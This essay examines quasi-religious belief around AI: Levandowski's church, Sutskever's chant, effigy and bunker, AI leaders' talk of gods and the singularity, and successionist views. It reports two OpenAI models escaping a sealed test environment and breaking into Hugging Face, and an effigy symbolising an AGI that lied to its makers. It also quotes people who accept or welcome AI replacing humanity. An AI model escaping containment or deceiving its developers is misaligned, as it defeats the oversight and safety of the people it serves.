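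The original church fails Durkheim's test of a moral community because it hardly had a community. It has a better claim to be a religion based on its founder's stated beliefs, if he was sincere.

Anthony Levandowski was probably sincere about the church's central idea. A publicity stunt is unlikely, because he filed the papers quietly, didn't mention them for two years and then ignored The Guardian's questions. A tax dodge is possible in principle, but the money sat untouched for about three years and then went to an unrelated charity. He also filed before he left Google in 2016, so he can't have invented the church to distract people from the lawsuit that followed, and he repeated the idea in 2023, when there was no lawsuit. This is much weaker evidence that the belief governed his life, since he spent five hours a week on the church, according to its own return.

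Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks Way of the Future may have been the most formal attempt to organise believers around an all-powerful AI. He considers Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's internet forum LessWrong, the largest and most influential. In it, a future superintelligence wants to have existed as early as possible, because the sooner it exists, the more good it can do. To encourage people in the past to build it, it tortures everyone who knew it might come and did not help. Levandowski, by contrast, hoped that people could earn the machine's affection.

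The comparison is useful because the basilisk had no officers, filings or funds, but caused more trouble. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it, and Epstein quotes him as saying that it had done psychological damage to some readers. But Epstein, in ranking the basilisk, treats a widely known idea as a religion with many members. People can worry about an argument without joining anything, and most people who repeat the basilisk story do so because they find it funny or absurd.

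### Did it affect any AI laboratory?

There is no evidence that Way of the Future influenced a decision at any AI laboratory, and no record that it advised a laboratory or recruited laboratory staff. The church's stated purpose included developing a Godhead, but it is not known to have spent any money on one. Its entire fund, which stayed in the bank, was less than a tenth of Thiel's early investment in DeepMind.

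Axios suggested that the church might come to be seen as an early indicator of how AI could change people's view of the world. It may, especially if large numbers of people start to treat chatbots as spiritual guides, but that would not mean that the church caused the change. Critics who cite Way of the Future as proof of what the industry believes are relying on one man and a set of forms.

Levandowski's beliefs could still have shaped his own engineering, since he held senior positions at well-funded companies. This is hard to rule out, but his career offers little evidence of it. He worked on self-driving vehicles before he founded the church, while it existed and after he closed it.

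## What rituals have been reported inside AI labs?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reportedly led staff in a chant about AGI and burned a wooden figure in front of the company's leaders. People often repeat these stories alongside a third, in which he told new researchers about a bunker, but that was a remark rather than a ritual. Anthony Levandowski planned public ceremonies for his church but apparently never held any.

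All three stories come mainly from the journalist Karen Hao. She and Charlie Warzel reported the chant and the burning in The Atlantic in November 2023, within days of the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) describes the burning more fully and adds the bunker. Willison noted in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a blog post with the same title as the article, that the article already drew on her research for a book, so the two accounts are not independent. But she interviewed more than 260 people, according to Big Think, and the excerpts in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* draw on more than 90 current and former employees.

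### "Feel the AGI"

Sutskever constantly said "Feel the AGI" at work, which Hao and Warzel took to mean that OpenAI was close to its ultimate goal. Three employees who had worked with him told them that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. Weeks after ChatGPT's release, he led employees in chanting the phrase at the company's 2022 holiday party, in a San Francisco science museum.

The chant has the vaguest sourcing of the three stories. Hao and Warzel spoke to ten current and former employees for the article, but they did not say how many of them were at the party, how many people joined in, or whether anyone was laughing. The employees who chanted their chief scientist's catchphrase at the Christmas party may have been expressing a faith, teasing him or just being polite.

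There is decent evidence that OpenAI staff used the phrase "feel the AGI" playfully. They made an emoji of it for Slack, the company's chat program. In Marketing AI Institute's *Ilya Sutskever's Surprise Departure from OpenAI*, the institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, says people at OpenAI often used it in "tongue-in-cheek ways". He adds that it was also a serious reminder that AI's abilities are already surprising and have no obvious ceiling at the human level. Roetzer was commenting from outside the company.

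Others have used the phrase with different intentions. Jan Leike, who ran a safety team with Sutskever, used it as a warning when he resigned in May 2024, urging his colleagues to learn to feel the AGI and to act with the gravity their work called for. In February 2025 Altman used it to promote a product, writing that testing GPT-4.5 had been more of a "feel the AGI" moment than he expected.

Jokes can also turn into convictions. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book, describes effective accelerationism, whose followers want to build AI as fast as possible. The movement began largely as a joke about effective altruism, which tries to calculate how to do the most good, but its adherents soon came to treat speed as a moral duty. Hao also told Big Think that she first took talk of AI utopia and doom for rhetoric, then met people whose voices trembled as they described AI killing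 their families. So even if most people at the party were joking, some of them may have been serious a year later.

### The burning effigy

Sutskever commissioned a wooden effigy from a local artist to represent an "unaligned" AI and set fire to it at an offsite meeting of OpenAI's leaders, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy to show his commitment* (2023), which summarises the Atlantic article. The Atlantic's sources were two people "familiar with the event", who may not have seen it themselves.

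Hao has given two dates for the burning. In a November 2023 article, she and Warzel wrote that it had happened that year. Her book *Empire of AI* places it in September 2022 at Tenaya Lodge, a resort near Yosemite National Park. Sutskever could have burned two effigies, but it is more likely that the article has the wrong year. Hao and Warzel wrote it in a few days during a corporate crisis, whereas the book came out eighteen months later and is more specific.

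The earlier date, September 2022, places the burning before ChatGPT and before the commercial rush that set Sutskever against Altman the next year. This weakens Business Insider's presentation of the burning as a display of the concern for safety that seemed to lie behind Altman's dismissal. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 a month before the burning, so the company's leaders did have a new reason to think about where their work was heading.

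Hao's later account adds that the figure stood for an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be good, until the company found out that it was lying. Sutskever told the group that their duty was to destroy it.

This ritual was nearly the opposite of what Levandowski wanted, which was for his followers to worship a machine. Sutskever's colleagues watched one being symbolically executed. He was urging caution by asking them to be ready to give up an AGI that seemed to work, even though it would be the most valuable thing the company had ever made. In Wojcik's terms, the ritual was avertive, though it presupposed that OpenAI would be the company to build AGI and that its staff would notice the deception in time.

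Burning a wooden figure is also a fairly familiar practice in northern California. People burn one every year at Burning Man, a festival that began on a San Francisco beach in 1986 and is popular with technology workers. Such a ritual need not reflect strong feelings about its origin. The British burn effigies of Guy Fawkes every November, though few of them feel strongly about the Gunpowder Plot.

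### The bunker

In the summer of 2023, Sutskever met a group of new researchers to lay out a plan. One of them told Hao that Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and the researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would definitely build one before it released AGI, and that going inside would be optional.

The account of the exchange itself comes from that one witness. In the text that Slashdot quotes, two other sources confirmed only that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker. Later reports made the evidence sound stronger. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, wrote that the two others were present for the exchange, and Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, credited one of the remarks to "people present at the time".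 The original evidence is still reasonably good, because three people remember Sutskever talking about a bunker. That makes a one-off joke unlikely, although a running joke is still possible.

He wanted a bunker because he expected governments everywhere to covet such a powerful technology, and thought the core scientists would need protection. It would have been meant to keep out people rather than a hostile superintelligence, which a bunker probably wouldn't stop. The American scientists who designed the atomic bomb lived behind guarded fences at Los Alamos for somewhat similar reasons. There is no evidence that OpenAI ever started building the bunker.

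The religious interpretation comes from the researcher, who told Hao that Sutskever was among those who believe AGI "will bring about a rapture", and added, "Literally, a rapture." In the Christian doctrine, Christ takes the faithful up to heaven at the end of the age. The two stories are somewhat alike, because in both a select group escapes a time of upheaval. But this is one listener's description of someone else's beliefs, and Sutskever does not use the word in Hao's account of the meeting.

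Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, and another source told Hao that Sutskever thought AGI was imminent. Hinton spoke under his own name, unlike the people who described the chant, the fire and the bunker, so his account is better evidence of what Sutskever believed, but it describes a forecast rather than a ritual.

The other sources had a good reason to stay anonymous. Marketing AI Institute reported in 2024 that some OpenAI contracts appeared to take away the equity of employees who criticised the company. Sutskever is not known to have replied publicly to any of the three stories. OpenAI did not immediately answer Business Insider in 2023, and neither the company nor Sutskever answered Hetzner and Ivanova, who had asked outside office hours. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to her book, though shortly before its publication Altman recommended the two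 other books about him, both of which he had taken part in. Companies often ignore unflattering books, so this silence is only weak support for her account.

### What rituals do to groups

Durkheim would have expected the chant and the fire to affect the people present, though they may have had no effect on anyone, even if everything happened as Hao describes. In *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), he argued that rituals help to create beliefs as well as express them. He worked from other people's descriptions of Aboriginal Australian ceremonies that brought together people who spent much of the year in small, scattered groups. Being close to one another excited them, and as they shouted and moved together, each person's excitement increased everyone else's. They felt that some outside force had taken hold of them, a state Durkheim called "collective effervescence". He thought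 that the force was really the group itself, but that people attributed it to the emblem in front of them, and that seeing the emblem later revived the feeling.

Durkheim's theory could explain the chant of "feel the AGI" at the holiday party if the crowd was excited, but the published account doesn't establish that it was. Nobody had built AGI, so the employees could not have been feeling it. On Durkheim's view, they would have felt the power of the crowd and mistaken it for the power of the machine.

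To look for physical signs of effervescence, Konvalinka, Xygalatas and colleagues measured the heart rates of 38 people in a Spanish village where residents walk over hot coals (*Synchronized Arousal Between Performers and Related Spectators in a Fire-Walking Ritual*, 2011). The walkers' heart rates followed a similar pattern to those of relatives and friends who were watching, but not to those of visitors who didn't know them. The shared excitement seems to have depended on existing ties. OpenAI's leaders knew one another well, but watching a sculpture burn is much less frightening than watching a relative walk over hot coals.

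Another theory is that rituals work because they require sacrifice. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that, because anyone can profess a belief, people learn it more readily from those whose actions would make little sense if they didn't hold it. Martyrdom is the extreme case. Sosis and Bressler tested a related idea in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), using records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes. Religious communes that demanded more of their members, such as giving up certain foods or possessions, tended to last longer. Secular communes that demanded more did not. These are correlations, and communes that were already strong may have been able to demand more.

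By this standard the effigy was a weak signal, since Sutskever only had to pay an artist and take up some of his colleagues' time. By 2023 he had begun to spend half his time on safety, which was more convincing after a career devoted mostly to making AI more capable. OpenAI's promise to give his safety team 20 per cent of its computing power would have been more convincing still, but Leike's farewell message suggests that the plan did not work out.

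Chanting might bind a group together just because people do it in time with one another. In *Synchrony and Cooperation* (2009), Wiltermuth and Heath ran three experiments with 30, 96 and 105 participants. In the first, groups of three walked around a campus either in step or normally. In the other two, people moved plastic cups and sang along to "O Canada", either in time with one another or not. Those who had acted in synchrony cooperated more in games played for money afterwards. The effect did not depend on their feeling happier, which is a problem for Durkheim's view that emotion binds the group.

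Later research partly supports this. Mogan, Fischer and Bulbulia's 2017 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that synchrony made people more cooperative and helped them feel closer to one another. But *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research* (Atwood, Schachner and Mehr, 2022) showed that most published experiments did not adequately prevent the experimenters' expectations from influencing the results. Several replications with better controls had failed to find the original effects. In the same study, people who had not moved in synchrony with anyone guessed what it would do, and their guesses closely matched the published findings. The effect may therefore be partly or wholly a placebo.

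The experiments closest to OpenAI's case are about newly invented rituals. In *When Novel Rituals Lead to Intergroup Bias* (2017), Hobson, Gino and colleagues taught people arbitrary sequences of gestures and then tested whether they favoured members of their own group. Those who practised daily for a week showed a modest bias. Those who performed the ritual only once showed none. (Harvard later revoked Francesca Gino's tenure after finding misconduct in other papers, so this result could use a replication by someone else.)

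If that is right, one chant at one party probably had very little effect. Sutskever's daily repetition of the phrase could have had more, and so could everyday contact with colleagues who shared the beliefs. Hao told Big Think that some OpenAI employees' beliefs had shifted dramatically since they joined, and that everyone they spoke to from day to day talked in the same fervent way. In *Gods and Demons* she describes effective altruists in Silicon Valley who worked, lived, partied and slept almost exclusively with one another. Such a group arguably counts as Durkheim's moral community even without rituals. Any loyalty the chant created was not to Sutskever, who led it, since most employees sided with Altman when Sutskever helped to dismiss him eleven months later.

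We can't infer from three stories about one man how common such beliefs were among his colleagues. Journalists also look for striking scenes and leave out routine meetings.

### Other laboratories

There are no known reports of a comparable ritual at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The closest thing at Anthropic may be the regular company-wide talks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which staff call "Dario Vision Quests". The name borrows from a Native American rite, but the talks are staff meetings, and Amodei has said that he did not choose the name and tried to resist it.

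Clearer rituals take place just outside the companies. Since 2011, readers of LessWrong and their friends have held an annual Secular Solstice, where they sing about death, the indifference of the universe and the hope of a better future while the organisers dim the lights and then bring them back. This group overlaps heavily with the AI safety community, which Hao reports supplied many recruits to Anthropic and OpenAI. Some lab employees therefore probably attend, but in their own time. In August 2025, Wired described a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had retired. Fans of the model, not the company, organised it, and about 200 people came.

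Hao told Big Think that many Silicon Valley companies cultivate a sense of mission, but that OpenAI "took it to a different level". She may be right, though she has studied OpenAI far more closely than its rivals, and the crisis of November 2023 gave its employees an unusually strong reason to talk to reporters.

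## What do AI leaders mean when they speak of gods, demons and salvation?

The stories about Sutskever's chant and effigy come from colleagues who spoke to a journalist, mostly anonymously. The heads of AI companies have also used religious language in public, on tape or in print, so the only dispute about those remarks is what they meant. They have used this language to make four claims: that AI is dangerous, that it will be immensely powerful, that a long-awaited moment has arrived, and that AI will free people from disease, ageing and poverty.

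### Demons and gods

Elon Musk gave the best-known warning at an MIT symposium in October 2014, when an audience member asked whether he planned to go into AI and whether it was close to ready for use. Klee gives his full answer in *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*. Musk guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and said he increasingly favoured some regulatory oversight, perhaps international. He then said that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon.

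Salon's *We're summoning the demon* (2014) reports that the audience laughed. The questioner asked whether this meant no HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on Mars, and Musk said HAL would be like a puppy dog in comparison.

In Musk's comparison, the man with the pentagram fails because he overestimates his control over the demon. Vinge had made the same point about intelligent machines in 1993 without mentioning demons. Musk did not suggest that AI was evil or supernatural, and he proposed a secular remedy, government oversight.

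Speakers usually compare AI to God to convey its power rather than its goodness. Associated Press' *AI Apocalypse* (2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and began to warn the public about AI, as saying that it "really is godlike". Hinton wants the public to press politicians to do something about it. Musk told a New York Times conference in November 2023 that "Digital God" would exist before the courts had decided the copyright cases against AI companies, and he has also said that Larry Page wanted to build a "Digital God". The phrase "God-like AI" became popular through a 2023 Financial Times essay by Ian Hogarth, who invested in AI companies but did not run one.

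Altman (2026) borrowed from Tolkien to try to explain why the heads of AI companies fight so bitterly. In a blog post written within a day of someone throwing a Molotov cocktail at his house in April, he said that once people see AGI they can't unsee it, and that this has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes them do crazy things. By the ring he meant the "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI, rather than AGI itself. Few company heads have come so close to describing belief in AGI as a creed that takes people over. The explanation also suited him, since he was about to face Musk in court and in the same post he accused Musk of having wanted sole control of OpenAI.

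### The moment arrives

On 25 July 2026 Altman said on the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) also quotes him as saying that he had been waiting for this his whole life and that it would be "awesome for the world". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

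Altman's remark recalls Simeon in the Gospel of Luke, an old man who has waited for the Messiah and can die in peace once he has seen him. But *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also told the podcast he was thinking about "what is the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade. People who believe that history has reached its goal don't usually start looking for their next project, so Altman may not believe this.

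Altman had announced much the same arrival thirteen months earlier, in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon". The essay describes a gradual singularity in which wonders soon become routine and whole classes of jobs disappear, but people in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes. Altman promised neither the sudden change nor the perfect world that Cohn's sects expected, although he did write that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

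Others have made similar announcements. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X in reply to a post about recent advances, including the Hugging Face break-in. Demis Hassabis was more restrained. By August 2026, he had said that people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

Riemer and Peter object that OpenAI's models don't satisfy Vinge's definition, because a model cannot change itself while it runs. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Riemer and Peter are right about any single model, but Good's intelligence explosion only needed machines to design better machines, and AI now does part of that work. Axios notes that people still choose the research goals and check the results. Altman was stretching the word, though people can at least use evidence to argue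 with him about it.

### Salvation in plain prose

Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes the largest promises. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described what might happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI", his preferred term, arrives. If everything went right, he thought, AI would defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty, and the human lifespan might double to about 150 years. He wrote that he meant these predictions "earnestly and sincerely", and that all of them could easily be wrong.

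Altman said in September 2025 that AI might work out how to cure cancer if it had ten gigawatts of computing power. Kurzweil, who has made such forecasts for longer than either of them, told the Associated Press that people would be a million times more powerful by 2045. When the reporter asked whether he considered AI his religion, he eventually said yes. He explained that his thoughts about the future affected his attitude to being here at all, which would meet Tillich's test of ultimate concern.

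These promises are the closest in content to what religions offer, but apart from Kurzweil's answer they contain hardly any religious words. Musk's demon, by contrast, is a religious image for a fairly ordinary worry about control. According to a summary by the bot AutoTL and DR, Vox journalist Sigal Samuel found in 2023 that Altman and Musk mostly described their visions of AGI in secular language. Searching for religious words is therefore a poor way to find quasi-religious belief, because it turns up a lot of jokes and misses most of the eschatology.

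### The insiders who object

In the essay where he made these promises, Amodei also wrote that he was often put off by people who talk about AGI as if it were their mission to bring it about single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to view "practical technological goals in essentially religious terms".

Not everyone is convinced that Amodei avoided religious thinking in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Continuations' *Machina Deus* finds a deep longing under the essay's "veneer of rational argument" and connects it with humanity's old desire to be ruled by a god. The essay's title lends this reading some support, since Amodei took it from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over everyone. But he also wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and much of the essay is about limits that a god would not face: cells grow at their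 own speed, data run short, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and clinical trials take years.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei used "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". He thought that some of the least sensible people in the debate had become prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In a footnote he called prophecies of salvation and of doom unhelpful for basically the same reasons.

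This is a fair criticism of tone, but it is less clear that it applies to anyone's reasoning. Like the pessimists, Amodei expects AI to surpass people at essentially everything within a few years and thinks it might escape human control. He disagrees with them mainly about method. He thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that AI models have repeatedly behaved in ways nobody predicted from first principles. He could hold that view without calling them religious, and the label is convenient for the head of a company whose work some of them want to stop. He also uses religious language himself, calling the present a "rite of passage" and saying that survival will depend on "our spirit and our soul".

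Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark tweeted in March 2023 that he sometimes thought much of the enthusiasm for AGI was "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture". Christianity Today's *AI's Hopes and Dreams are Christianity Repackaged* quotes the tweet via Samuel. Geraci similarly told the Associated Press that AI might appeal to people in Silicon Valley who had pushed aside ordinary approaches to transcendence.

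Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff, disagrees. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026), she reports that "building God" is a running joke at Bay Area parties and that nobody she has met means it literally. She thinks the work brings AI researchers close to old questions about what people are and what comes after, but that they did not take it up to fill a gap left by God. She has started going to churches and synagogues, and she prays. This counts slightly against Clark's theory, because someone who had found a religious outlet in AGI would have less reason to look for one in a synagogue. But she is one person, and she works for one of the companies in question.

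The other two objectors ran competing businesses. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said on a 2024 podcast that people in the industry who talk about building "one true AI" almost seem to think they are "creating God or something". He was promoting Meta's AI at the time, and a year later Meta had a division named after superintelligence.

Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, told the New York Times in April 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". He said he did not believe in AGI because he was a strong atheist. This is a poor argument, because an atheist can still expect a machine to do most office work. Hogg (2025) points out in *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans* that Mensch also wanted light regulation in Europe, which might explain why he played down the more alarming forecasts. He was hardly a sceptic about the technology, since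 he thought workers would have to retrain within about two years.

### "Magic intelligence in the sky"

Altman's most quoted phrase, "magic intelligence in the sky", sounds like a description of heaven or God when it is quoted without the rest of the sentence. The Associated Press listed it alongside Peter Thiel's remarks about the Antichrist.

In a November 2023 interview with the Financial Times, quoted by The Decoder, Sam Altman listed what people thought OpenAI sold: software for developers, ChatGPT and a new store for customised chatbots. He said these weren't really its products but channels into "our one single product, which is intelligence, magic intelligence in the sky".

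The "sky" in that sentence is probably the cloud. Customers use OpenAI's models over the internet, and the models run in distant data centres, many of them Microsoft's. "Magic" is a common word in advertising, and Apple launched the iPad as a "magical" device in 2010. So a paraphrase would be that OpenAI sells one product, intelligence over the internet, in several forms.

Altman's interest in raising money also helps clarify what he meant. OpenAI was unprofitable, Microsoft had invested $10 billion that year, and he was hoping for more. To an investor, a single product that everybody will want is worth more than several modest ones. The rest of the interview was also not very prophetic. He called predicting GPT-5's abilities a "fun guessing game" and said that language alone would probably not be enough for AGI.

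In context, the phrase is a sales metaphor. Altman may still be sincere about AGI, which he described in the same interview as the purpose of all the selling. Context also doesn't always weaken a remark this much. "I've been waiting for this my whole life" means about the same in the full podcast.

### Belief or figure of speech?

AI leaders mostly use gods and demons as figures of speech, which can usually be put in plain words without losing the claim. "Summoning the demon" means that people who think they can control AI are probably wrong, and "godlike" means far more capable than people. Their promises, such as Amodei's prediction about disease, are literal. The metaphors can still shape how people think. For example, someone who keeps calling AI a god may start to assume that there will be only one and that nobody could hope to restrain it.

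In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson suggested to Altman that people worship AI because they sense something larger than its human inputs, and asked if he had ever felt that. Altman replied that there was "nothing to me at all that feels divine about it", according to Cockatoo's transcript. He also said the models were not alive, because they do nothing unless somebody asks, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's interview on The Tucker Carlson Show* (2025). He was talking about existing models and might answer differently about a superintelligence.

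There is better evidence that OpenAI's leaders sincerely expect AGI. CyberEd's *What Does OpenAI Really Want*, a repost of a 2023 Wired profile, mentions that OpenAI's financial documents provided for the possibility that AI would wipe out the economic system. This suggests the company took the possibility seriously, since companies seldom joke in documents for investors, though such a clause also shows investors how much they might gain. The reporter asked several executives whether someone who did not believe AGI was coming could work there comfortably, and most thought not.

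### Recruits and money

A company that hires only believers gets staff who share its aims, and Altman had thought about this early. In *Successful people*, written two years before OpenAI existed, he repeated a saying he had heard from the technology executive Qi Lu, which ranks people who create religions above those who create countries or companies. He added that the most successful founders set out to create "something closer to a religion", and find at some point that a company is the easiest way to do it.

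In this post, Sam Altman used the saying to explain why big companies rarely begin as a change of plan by a start-up whose first idea failed. He argued that great founders care about something before they care about having a company. On that account the mission has to be real, or at least the founder has to think so. Critics often treat the post as a confession, but what he wrote is milder. Calf Kicker's *Before OpenAI, Sam Altman Argued the Most Powerful Companies Function Like Religions* attributes to him a sentence that does not appear in the post, that the best way to build a religion is to build a company. It also reports Karen Hao's argument that he deliberately applied the idea when he founded OpenAI.

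The link with money is clearest in Altman's promise about cancer, which he made in a post about building data centres. He wrote that with ten gigawatts, AI might cure cancer or might tutor every student on earth, and that nobody wants to choose between them, "so let's go build". He was asking readers who hesitated over the cost to weigh it against a cure for cancer. A few lines later, he said that OpenAI would soon explain how it planned to finance the construction, and that more computing power was the key to more revenue.

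Geraci told the Associated Press that this kind of fantasy made little money twenty years ago, but now "there's a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner". That incentive probably explains why such talk is so common and why it appears in announcements about finance. It can't explain where the talk came from, because Moravec and Yudkowsky were promising immortality when nobody stood to earn much from it. It is also a poor explanation for Musk's talk of a demon, since he had not yet entered the field and frightening an audience is an unusual way to attract investment.

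### Political influence

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the frightening prophecy about superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe cast themselves as the guardians who must prevent it, which lets them ask for enormous resources and freedom to act as they choose. Meanwhile, he says, governments worry about future superintelligence and neglect people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. In The Independent's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, compares the four big American AI chiefs to prophets with rival gospels, each of whom says that AI is so dangerous that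 he alone must build it.

The timing of some remarks fits this reading. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026) reported that Altman had announced the singularity and planned to show OpenAI's newest model to the Trump administration. Over the following weeks, according to Axios, the company briefed officials in Washington on that model's results in mathematics. An official who believes that the singularity has begun would probably be more willing to talk to the company. But OpenAI also had real results to report, and a company with important news would have briefed officials anyway.

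One objection to O'Sullivan is that Musk and Altman have both asked for regulation, which people who want a free hand would not usually do. He reasonably answers that rules about extreme future risks leave a company's present business mostly alone. His main American example is an executive order that placed its strictest duties on the largest models, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, nearly a year before the essay came out. If fear of superintelligence was a strategy for shaping American policy, it was not working very well by the time the essay was published. A month after that, Amodei complained that policymakers had rejected even modest proposals.

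O'Sullivan also infers the motives behind such talk too quickly from its effects. He calls the shift of attention "neither accidental nor benign", but a sincere warning would shift attention in the same way. If executives were exaggerating their fears for influence, they would probably be calmer in private, but Jacob Coxon reported the opposite from inside Anthropic. People who reject religious language also have political interests, as Mensch did when he asked for light regulation, so having such interests does not distinguish them from the people who use it.

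His best point is that people have long predicted AGI within five to twenty years, which is soon enough to justify spending now but too far away for anyone to hold them to the prediction yet. Altman gave up that protection when he said the moment had come. People can now ask him why patients still die of the diseases AI was going to cure, and he can no longer answer that the singularity is twenty years away.

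## Which developers would accept AI replacing humanity?

Amodei and Altman promise people cures and long lives, but a few developers have said they could accept a future without people. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* defines such ideologies more broadly, as ones that frame the replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. "Inevitable" probably doesn't belong in the definition, since someone can predict the replacement without approving of it.

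Successionists also differ from others who would like humanity to disappear. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* points out that philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists want no more creatures like us, whereas successionists want something to take our place.

Critics often conflate three positions, which can be called merger, inheritance and replacement. Merger means that people join with machines through brain implants or uploading, and something of them survives. Inheritance means that AI runs the world while people live on. Levandowski hoped for this, and imagined people as the machine's beloved elders. Replacement means that people die out, as Moravec expected of everyone who did not upload.

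### Altman's merger

Sam Altman argued for merger in *The Merge*, an essay from 2017. He thought it had already begun, because phones told people what to do and social media determined how they felt. Two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, he reasoned, so merging was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

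Altman therefore recommended merging as a way to avoid being replaced. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, sees merging as a form of replacement, because uploaded minds without bodies would be a new species. Whether this objection applies depends on the kind of merger Altman had in mind. His examples included becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", which would not make humans extinct. Uploading, which he told the New Yorker in 2016 he would love, is a harder case. As with Moravec's robot surgeon, it is unclear whether the uploaded person would survive.

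In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them". Torres thinks he was trying to calm people worried about layoffs. Perhaps he was, but the post fits the 2017 essay better than Torres allows.

Elon Musk has also talked about merging, and told a court in 2026 that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, aims for "AI-human symbiosis". He has used the bootloader comparison, and Truthdig quotes him as expecting almost all intelligence to be digital one day, with biological intelligence as a "backstop" in case the machines prove brittle. These are forecasts rather than endorsements.

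### Sutton's succession

Richard Sutton has gone further than Altman under his own name. He helped pioneer reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, so he is a developer as well as an academic.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable. He said that no government or organisation runs the world with a single point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

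The last step is the weakest, because intelligence isn't the only thing that brings power. People did come to dominate less intelligent animals, but the cleverest people seldom run countries. The conclusion is also vaguer than it sounds, since Sutton said that the successors would be AI "or augmented humans", which could include people who merge with AI.

Sutton has a separate reason to welcome succession. He regards designed minds as one of the four great stages of the universe, a sequence that began with dust and stars. He told Patel that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified. He recommended pride, and did so again in his talk *The future of AI* (2026).

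David Price of the Wall Street Journal asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. According to excerpts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and said "I think it would be OK" if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

He sounded different in 2026, when investors interviewed him for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. When one asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right at Oak Lab, he said, "I don't think that's true at all," and added that the world would become more interesting for them. Few founders would tell investors that their work would make humans irrelevant, but he may have meant both answers. He told Price only that he would accept replacement on a condition, and never said the condition was met.

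### Enthusiasts at the edge of the industry

Daniel Faggella is a more committed successionist than Sutton, but he isn't a developer; he runs Emerj, an AI market-research firm, and a podcast. He thinks the moral aim of AGI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and valuable that "you would gladly prefer" it to decide the future of life. In 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. According to a Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he said the event was not about AGI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

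Faggella's definition of a worthy successor is hard to disagree with, because a machine counts as worthy only if people would gladly prefer it to be in charge. The dispute is over whether anyone could build such a machine and who would decide that it was worthy. Faggella does not welcome just any successor, and his conversation with Robert Wright (2026) included a segment on scenarios to avoid.

Effective accelerationism, the movement for building AI as fast as possible, has a stronger connection to the industry. An early website of the movement declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", according to Religion News Service. The movement's founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has a company that aims to build highly efficient computers, so he is a developer only if hardware makers count. He calls the movement a "meta-religion" about faith in the universe's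 drive towards more intelligent systems.

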